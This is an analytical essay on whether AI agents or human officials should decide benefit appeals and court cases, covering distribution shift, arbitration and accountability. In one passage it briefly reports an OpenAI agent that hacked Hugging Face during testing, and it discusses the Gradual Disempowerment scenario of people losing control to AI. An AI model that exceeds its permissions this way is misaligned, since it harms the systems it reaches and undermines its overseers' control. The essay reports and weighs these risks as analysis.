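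OpenAI says the model should raise what it has noticed and leave the decision to the person. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to add the note without asking. (thezvi finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts.) In the benefit office, an agent that behaved like this would find the hospital letter and tell the caseworker that the refusal looked wrong, but would not act on this by itself.

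*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, defends judgement more generally. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But it argues that rules fail to anticipate every situation, while good judgement "can adapt to novel situations and weigh competing considerations". This is close to Kaplow's contrast between rules and standards, with a model in place of the official.

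Anthropic gives two reasons for generally preferring judgement. The first is that Claude is highly capable, and people trust experienced senior professionals to use their judgement instead of holding them to a checklist. The second is that Anthropic thinks training a model in even a narrow behaviour can change its broader understanding of itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and carry that attitude into other work. Anthropic used to give Claude a list of standalone principles, but moved away from this because it came to believe that models need to understand the reasons behind them.

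The constitution should not be read as a licence for AI officials. Anthropic says that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A wrong criminal sentence or a wrongly stopped benefit is arguably severe enough to meet the first condition, and the third applies when claimants have a reason to distort the facts. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

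Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is weaker evidence than how the models do behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its document. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### The case for an AI arbitrator

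Bridget McCormack came to this view after years of supervising human judges. She was chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court before she led the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs a private alternative to the courts. In an interview published as The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, she says that DNA exonerations point to errors in 3 to 5% of convictions, a rate she considers far too high for such serious decisions. She adds that appeal courts reverse a significant number of rulings and that 92% of Americans cannot afford help with their legal problems. Because most people get no legal help, an AI system might be an improvement for them even if it were worse than a good judge with time to spare.

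The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025. The two sides first submit their claims and evidence. AI agents break each claim down into the elements that the party has to prove, match the evidence to them and set out the relevant law. The system shows the parties its account of the dispute so that they can confirm or correct it, then drafts an award, the arbitrator's binding decision. A human arbitrator checks the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, the system learned from past AAA construction awards and from examples that experts had labelled.

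McCormack says she undervalued the step in which the parties check the summary. She cites research finding that people accept losing more readily and trust the institution more when they feel heard and understand what happened. The step may also help with broken-leg cases. A party whose hospital stay is missing from the summary can say so before the system drafts anything, which the claimant in the newspaper's example never gets to do. A tired judge could also ask the parties whether anything is missing, but a judge with a long list of cases may not have the time.

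The project offers little evidence so far that AI judges well. Both parties have to opt in, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, and the service takes only cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents. It had one case on its docket at the time of the February 2026 interview. As of March it had not issued an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20 to 25% in October 2025, before the service opened, so those figures can't come from awards in live cases. In the same sheet, the association says that the AI does not decide cases on its own.

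McCormack also has a professional interest in the idea. Perez (2026), in *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*, reported that she would step down on 2 October, and Arnold (2026), in *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*, reported that she was going to run the judiciary business of an AI company. This doesn't make her wrong about judges, and her claim is more modest than the interview's title suggests. She thinks that the law should be predictable in most cases, where courts already know what a rule means, but that it cannot be deterministic in new areas, such as the first cases under a new statute. Many of the cases that call for adaptive judgement are in such areas.

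The human arbitrator's part in the award is also open to dispute. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, in which a losing claimant alleged that a human arbitrator had relied on AI so heavily that he "outsourced his adjudicative role". The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not rule on how much reliance is too much. Under the AAA's own standards, arbitrators should review the evidence directly and deliberate for themselves. An arbitrator who follows these standards closely will lose some of the time that the system saves.

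### Auditing the system instead of each decision

If AI systems became good enough at judging, officials might be able to check a system as a whole and spend less effort on its individual decisions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) develops a version of this idea for US government agencies. He starts from what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to handle complex problems, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said of one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

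Courts often cannot judge the substance of a decision, so they check the procedure, and procedures accumulate. Caputo's example is a recent revision of the US limit on fine-particle air pollution, which changed one number after three years and 700,000 comments. He thinks AI could break this pattern by letting overseers question a huge record themselves and find the assumptions a decision depends on.

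Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, with its purpose, test results and versions. The law would specify when an update to a system amounts to changing the rule it applies, and the agency would have to go through a formal process before making such an update. Courts would defer to agencies on the basis of proper audits of their systems, instead of the agencies' expertise. The rule on updates is especially relevant to changing conditions, because a new version of a benefits agent could start treating late appeals more strictly overnight, in every office, without anyone having amended the regulation. Caputo expects audits to reduce the overall burden of procedure, because one evaluation can cover many decisions.

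He suggests more tentatively that better methods for aligning AI systems with human aims, and for seeing how they work inside, may eventually let overseers verify the substance of decisions in ways that are impossible with human officials. Overseers cannot look inside a caseworker's mind, for example, to check whether she really weighed the hospital letter. If such methods became reliable, people would have less reason to recheck every case.

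An accurate system can still hide a choice of values. Suppose that two systems each decide 1,000 late appeals with 95% accuracy. The first wrongly refuses 40 sick claimants and accepts 10 bad excuses, while the second wrongly refuses 10 and accepts 40. Choosing between them means deciding how many bad excuses it is worth accepting to avoid wrongly refusing one sick claimant, and an audit that reports only accuracy would leave that decision to whoever built the system. Agencies would catch this if they strictly applied Caputo's own standard for a comprehensible decision, which requires that outsiders can understand the trade-offs as well as the evidence.

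### Old records and new latitude

Most of the evidence for machines comes from stable settings, and this is the main weakness in their case. Researchers typically build a formula on one set of cases and test it on others from a similar population, so a good result is weak evidence of how the formula will perform after a new law or an epidemic. Defenders can reply that people's intuition also suffers when conditions change, and that an office can refit a formula once new outcomes arrive, while experienced staff may take years to unlearn a habit. Both points are fair, but they help only after someone has noticed the change.

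Defenders can also say that agents, unlike formulas, can reason about situations that are new to them. That may be true, but then the studies that Meehl and Grove collected no longer support the argument, because those studies tested formulas. An agent differs from a regression equation about as much as a caseworker does, so researchers need to test agents themselves under changed conditions. One way to do this is to hold contests in which AI systems and people forecast the same future events.

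Another objection is that a model given latitude may exceed its task. CNA mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. This is relevant because adaptive judgement sometimes means departing from an instruction, and a system that can do this can also do it for a bad reason. The incident doesn't show that the agent couldn't judge a benefit claim.

People exceed their authority too, and an office can restrict what an agent can do. It could let the agent accept late appeals on its own but require it to send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. That would limit the harm from a bad departure from the rules, if the caseworker read the file. It would do less to help a claimant whose case called for a departure the office had never thought to allow.

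## The view that people should decide even where AI is competent

Many people defend human decision-makers by saying that people catch mistakes that machines miss. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find this defence plausible for now but expect it to "wear thin as technology evolves", so they look for one that would still hold if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Suppose the benefit office's agent now reads every hospital letter and decides late appeals more accurately than the caseworker does. People who think she should still decide have to explain why, and they have offered at least six arguments.

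### Someone to answer for the decision

The most common argument is that public decisions can do serious harm, so someone must be accountable for them. Accountability means explaining a decision and, if it was wrong, correcting it and facing the consequences. On this view, a person must decide because AI systems cannot face consequences.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes a bargain in which officials give up some freedom of action in return for job security and little blame for decisions that follow the rules. According to the paper, this bargain works only with people who want promotion or fear prison, and so respond to penalties. A public office is legitimate when a chain of such people leads up to elected representatives. The article in The National adds that automation shifts this responsibility to the fewer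 people who remain.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the main danger in this argument the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, protecting the technology.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could produce a crumple zone of this kind. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, and a human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it. The department would investigate any discrepancy. A referee who has a few minutes per case, and whose disagreement triggers an inquiry,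 has a strong incentive to sign, even if the investigations may help find faults in the tool. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review.

Institutions can also answer for decisions themselves. A benefit office can apologise, repay money and change its procedures, whoever or whatever made the mistake. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks", and argue that they result from design decisions, not from AI itself. They want organisations to keep clear lines of human accountability and ensure staff can check whether a system is working. Even clear lines of accountability can place responsibility on the wrong party. *Human Rights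 and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which makes the whole organisation a crumple zone.

Defenders can reply that an institution feels nothing when a court fines it, so some person has to bear the consequences, and that this person must have the time to read the file and the authority to reverse the result. Both points are right, but the person could be the manager who chose the system and approved its tests. The argument establishes only that a person must answer for each decision, not that a person must make it.

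### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer an argument that does require a person to make the decision:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. An AI system can never be a defendant or a claimant.
3. So AI systems should not judge people, however accurate they are.

They call the ideal in the first premise role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror should have no stake in the verdict, but could one day be on trial. Because the juror knows this, the verdict is part of how a community governs itself. They suggest, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody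 could automate mercy even in principle.

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who also devised the syntax monster, is critical of AI judges but doubts this argument. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), he argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, one reason to want judges who live under the law is to stop a privileged group from imposing harsh rules that its members will never face. An AI judge belongs to no such group, though the people who configure it may.

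Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the relationship between the judge and the person being judged matters in itself. If only someone who could have needed mercy can show it, an AI system that shortens some prison sentences is lenient but not merciful. This reply won't persuade people who see mercy mainly as a benefit to the defendant, because the defendant is released on the same day whether a person or an AI shortens the sentence.

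The argument also fits some decisions better than others. Courts draw jurors from the public, so a juror could one day be a defendant. A caseworker with a secure job and good sick pay is much less likely ever to file a late benefit appeal herself, so role-reversal gives less reason to prefer her to an AI system.

### A right to a human decision

Some lawyers would let the person affected by a decision demand that a human make it. They reason that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, hearing reasons and receiving individual attention, and that only a human decision-maker can satisfy that interest. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in participation and reasons, the poor reasoning or lack of individual attention in machine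 decisions, and harmful effects on others. He concludes that none justifies a general right.

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, regulation scholar Cary Coglianese sets out several of Huq's points. Officials often don't give reasons for their decisions either, for example when the police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Human decisions also don't always respect a person's dignity. A claimant may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a hurry and may dislike them, and some people would rather deal with a machine.

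Huq also warns that individual appeals may favour people with money. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he discusses exam grades that officials estimated from data during the pandemic. If wealthy parents are the most likely to appeal, some will win undeserved higher grades for their children, while poorer students with wrongly low grades never complain. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision and have auditors or an ombudsman enforce that right. In the technical sense, a system is well calibrated if about 20% of the claims it rates as having a 20% risk of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. Huq's version also covers due process, privacy and equality.

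Calibration describes a system's decisions as a whole, but a claimant cares about their own case. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it. If the check had been right about 99% of applicants, an auditor might have passed it, and Taylor would still have had no assistance. So even a well-calibrated system needs some way to reopen individual cases.

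Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, has connected human review to individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. If 70% of people who have missed two earlier deadlines have no good excuse for missing a third, a system that refused them all would be right seven times in ten. The remaining 30% could fairly complain that they had been judged on other people's behaviour instead of their own circumstances. Huq quotes a study by Binns and colleagues in which some people found "the very idea" of deciding important matters from past data unfair.

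But people generalise too. The caseworker accepts a hospital letter as an excuse because she knows that hospital patients often can't deal with their post. A decision-maker who used no generalisations could not interpret the letter. Even the Harris County magistrates, who had each defendant before them, mostly followed simple patterns in their rulings.

Individual justice is easier to defend if it means that officials must stay open to new facts. They may use general knowledge, but they must not decide in advance which facts could matter, and they must let the claimant add others. A scoring model with a fixed set of fields fails this test, but an agent that reads whatever the claimant sends and asks about what is missing might pass. Some claimants evidently still want a person to hear them, but that is a preference about who listens, and Huq expects such preferences to change as people get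 used to machines.

### Close calls and competing interests

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has suggested a reason for human judges that has nothing to do with accuracy. He gave the university's annual Ryerson Lecture on 16 April 2026, and reported experiments in which AI models followed the law more strictly than human judges did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he then named three obstacles to replacing judges:

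- AI systems cannot reliably explain their own reasoning, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the decision.
- Judges work in a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressures, and such a structure would be hard to reproduce artificially.
- Judges' published opinions tell an "official story" that differs from how they really decide, so a model trained on the opinions may learn the rhetoric and miss the reality.

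If Posner is right about the official story, then judges, too, often give reasons that are not their real ones, so an AI's inability to explain itself is a weaker objection than it first seems. But when a case could go either way, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin" so that people can argue about the result. A coin toss can't be accurate or inaccurate, so a more accurate machine would not meet his concern. When the law doesn't settle a case, the ruling is a choice, and the public can criticise the person who made it, change that person's mind or appoint someone else. People can also argue about a language model's rulings, but the model holds no office from which they could remove it.

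Fernando Monge, who writes a newsletter on government and technology, thinks much of government work involves choices of this kind. In *Government is a messy job* (2026), he describes it as arbitrating between conflicting interests, making calls that depend on values, building trust and answering for the result. If citizens of a democracy are entitled to settle such conflicts through people they can question and remove, then people should make these decisions even where an AI system is excellent at proposing a settlement, because the system has no authority to impose one.

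Monge builds on *Messy Jobs*, a book about the economics of work in which Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that the parts of jobs that machines struggle to master, such as judgement, coordination and accountability, will shape the future of work. In Monge's account of the book, a job is a bundle of tasks. AI can easily take over parts of a weak bundle, but separating the tasks in a strong bundle destroys value because they share context and responsibility. A caseworker who has worked through a file can explain her decision better, and having to justify the decision makes her understand the file better. Nevada's plan would separate these tasks by having the tool do the analysis and the referee sign it.

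This economic argument depends partly on what machines do badly, and they may improve, so it supports human authority less than it seems to. The book also notes that regulation and people's preferences affect how far AI can replace workers. For example, Monge says AI could technically do the job of a benefits claims processor, but the law still requires an official to answer for each decision.

The political argument doesn't depend on AI systems performing badly, but one difficulty with it is that the caseworker isn't elected either. She has authority because a legislature gave it to her office, and a legislature could authorise an AI system in a similar way. Another difficulty is that most late appeals raise no conflict of values that anyone still needs to settle.

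Defenders can answer that applying the law still requires value judgements. The legislature may never have decided how many bad excuses for missing a deadline to accept for the sake of one sick claimant. When the public changes its mind about what a deadline is for, someone also has to notice and change the trade-off. This is a good reason for people to set and revise the aims and to decide cases that raise a new conflict, but it does little to justify having a person sign every routine approval.

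### Institutions that need people

Better AI weakens most arguments for human decisions, but it strengthens one of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Applied to public services, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and take their custom elsewhere, and partly because institutions cannot run without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
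2. Competent AI reduces the need for people.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people have less power to correct them, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. So people should keep a substantial part in running institutions, even where AI would be more efficient.

Kulveit and colleagues call more generally for protecting human influence, and the final step is one way to do that. They compare a state run by AI to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. They also point out that officials apply the law with discretion and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. A government that replaced these people with AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which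 laws to pass and even what the existing law was.

Schmitz and Bryson describe a related safeguard: officials differ in their moral outlook, which lets them correct each other, question instructions and blow the whistle. AI that behaves the same way everywhere could reduce this variety and make it easier for a government to carry out extreme policies. Differences between judges make a defendant's sentence depend on luck, but the same variety across a whole country may mean that some officials refuse to carry out a cruel order.

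Needing people may not keep institutions decent. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies run entirely by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They reply that even the worst of these regimes depended on people, which limited them and eventually helped bring them down. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, although it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future, and its likelihood depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

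Replacing one caseworker at a benefit office with AI disempowers nobody. An office that keeps her bears the whole cost, while the gain is spread across society. The argument therefore supports government-wide limits on replacing staff more than it supports any single applicant's claim to a human caseworker. It also does not support keeping staff who approve whatever reaches them, because they do not restrain anyone.

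On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

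Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister asks for "control at every level" and suggests that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. American support looks doubtful, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

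Burnham's principle concerns control of the most advanced AI systems and doesn't require people to make every decision. A government could respect all four guardrails and let AI decide every benefit claim, provided that people could detect failures and intervene. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, came closer to the view that people should decide when he said at the G20 in November 2025 that "ultimate responsibility for decision-making must always remain with human beings", according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. Even this allows a machine to make decisions if a person takes responsibility for them.

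### The price of a human decision

Human decisions take time. At Nevada's figures, 1,000 appeals would take 3,000 hours under the old process and about 83 under the new one. People without an income wait during those hours, and the state pays for the work. Defenders of human decisions can fairly say that a person who spends five minutes on an appeal is hardly deciding it, but then they have to justify the wait and the expense of spending three hours.

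Human involvement doesn't always reduce accuracy. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and Huq reports that roughly 85% of these flags were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false. The staff seem to have made the flags considerably more accurate, though they may have handled different kinds of claims. Huq calls the 44% rate not much better than flipping a coin, but this understates how well the staff did. If one claim in twenty were fraudulent, 95% of flags made by coin toss would be false.

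The harder case is one where the AI works well, as in Huq's example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city stopped using the tool and went back to human decisions, and it then found defective pipes far less often. Someone who believes in self-government may think that residents were entitled to make that choice. But the burden fell on the households whose defective pipes stayed in the ground longer, including any that had wanted to keep the tool.

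Suppose that the caseworker wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 sick claimants and the agent would wrongly refuse 20. If she keeps making the decisions, 40 more people go without their benefit, at least until they appeal. Someone who cares only about accountability can avoid these extra errors by letting the agent decide and making a manager answer for it, but the role-reversal argument requires a person to do the judging. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez openly accept this consequence, and would keep "certain spheres" of judgement human even if machines were better "in every utilitarian sense". Their position is coherent for jury trials, where a community may value judging its own members enough to tolerate more errors, but it is much harder to defend to a sick claimant who needs the money for rent.

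One solution is to let claimants choose, so that those who prefer a caseworker can knowingly accept the greater risk of error. Coglianese notes that many people already like automated services, such as eBay's system for settling disputes, and he thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision instead of a human one. However, choice can't protect what the argument from responsiveness is meant to protect. If nearly everyone chose the faster and more accurate machine, the office would soon have no caseworkers left, even though each person might have chosen sensibly.

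## Whether AI systems cope when their assumptions fail

A claimant who chooses the machine because it makes fewer errors is relying on a record from conditions that may not last. Public services have used scoring models for longer than language-model agents, and one of the best-documented failures of scoring models happened in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

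Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to treat it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. His hospital set the alert threshold at 6.

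In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, a hospital switched off its sepsis model's alerts. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alarms.

Developers use data from past patients to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each recorded fact adds to the score. The weights then stay the same until someone retrains the model. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients with a certain temperature and pulse used to develop bacterial sepsis, but only 3 in 100 did in April 2020, because the coronavirus was causing most of the fevers. The recorded facts x are the same as before, but P(y|x) has dropped from 10% to 3%. The model still gives these patients a score of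 10, which is above the threshold, so nurses get an alert and cannot tell from the score that it is outdated.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems. The model flagged 9% of patients per day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first Covid case and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

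Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts don't prove that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to need an alert. But the loss of healthier patients can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day, or 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients being in more danger, from the model misreading Covid, or from both.

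Nurses noticed the problem and reported more alerts than they could cope with. The hospital's AI committee, which Singh chaired, then stopped the alerts. The decision was defensible even if many of the alerts were accurate, because hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, and these routines might not have suited Covid patients.

Most changes are less dramatic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, about 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more case than before and raise seven more false alarms. Staff could easily overlook such a change because they are used to false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a sepsis score produced six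 false alerts for every true one at the chosen threshold. The Michigan nurses noticed a sudden flood of alerts, but they might not have noticed a slow decline.

Developers can build a model to detect some of the cases where its assumptions fail. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. This should work best when a patient's recorded data look unusual. A patient with a new disease but a familiar temperature and pulse might still get a confident score.

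### When a prediction changes the outcome

The model itself can also cause the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it affects the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a simple formula for such feedback, which amounts to:

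average outcome = s(x) + β × h(x)

Here h(x) is the model's prediction for a case with recorded facts x, s(x) is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose s(x) is 10% for some group of borrowers and β is 0.5. The bank predicts that 10% will default and sets its interest rate to match, and 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15% default. It retrains the model on the new records, predicts 15% and raises the rate, and 17.5% default. If this continues, predictions and defaults both settle at 20%. The predictions are then exactly right, so an audit that checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the bank's response to the predictions causes half of the defaults.

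If β is negative, a prediction makes itself less likely to come true, as when drivers crowd onto the road that a traffic app recommended. Similarly, if a nurse responds to a good sepsis alert in time and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may count the alert as a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too strong for a prediction that nobody acts on, but public services usually make predictions to act on them.

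The usual remedy is to keep retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence is small enough and some technical conditions hold. Hardt shows that it can also work when the influence is strong and positive, if developers add a penalty for large predictions. The predictions are then proportional to s(x), so the bank would at least rank its borrowers correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if the feedback is stronger for some people than for others, for example if a high interest rate ruins poor borrowers more often than rich ones. If s(x) and β keep changing, there may be no stable point. Retraining also needs outcomes to learn from, so it comes too late for the first people a change affects.

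### Games without instructions

A language-model agent usually has fixed weights while it works, too. But it can read new information, take notes and try things out, so it might learn how a changed world works without retraining. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests whether AI systems can learn this way, using 135 small video games that the foundation's own studio designed. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

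The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The thinking a system does between moves doesn't count.

The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, though not everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two finished. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. When the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's result, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best AI models scored below 1% with either baseline.

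ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why two slightly later models did no better. The models often saw what a single action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for old ones, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did. Winning didn't expose the mistake, and the model carried it into the next level and never recovered. An office routine can also succeed for the wrong reason until conditions change.

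The scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, report:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
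| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's tools also preserve its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. The jump from 30.2% in July to 99.9% in September was therefore partly due to a change of setup. With the same setup, the score rose from 30.2% to 62.7%. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if they are open to every customer and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An office would presumably use whichever setup worked best, but it should test that whole setup, because the same model can score 30 points lower with different software around it.

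With the memory tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison slightly favours the model, since the human players had no scratch pad. The model's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

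Some researchers suspected that developers had trained their models for this kind of game. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make a big jump, and Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The model did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be a fluke, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Practice with similar games may explain part of the rise but probably not all of it, because the games used for scoring are secret and the foundation deliberately made them different from the public ones.

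These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can handle only situations that resemble its training data. They are weaker evidence against Melanie Mitchell's claim that AI can't deal reliably with the "everything else" outside the data, because everything that matters in these games is on the grid or in a few hidden rules. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player also starts each game knowing that it is unfamiliar. The caseworker's problem is harder to spot, because nobody announces that a routine which worked for years has stopped working.

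### One broken assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues come closer to her problem in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026). They tested terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. They started with tasks that GPT-5.5 could already do and looked for an assumption that a successful attempt relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. Then they made that assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the grading. They kept an altered task only if the old solution failed, a new one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once.

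The adaptation gap is the difference between the success rates on the original and the altered tasks:

adaptation gap = P(base) − P(novel)

GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one set of tasks and from 88.8% to 79.7% on another. The average drop for the seven models was between 16.5 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the set.

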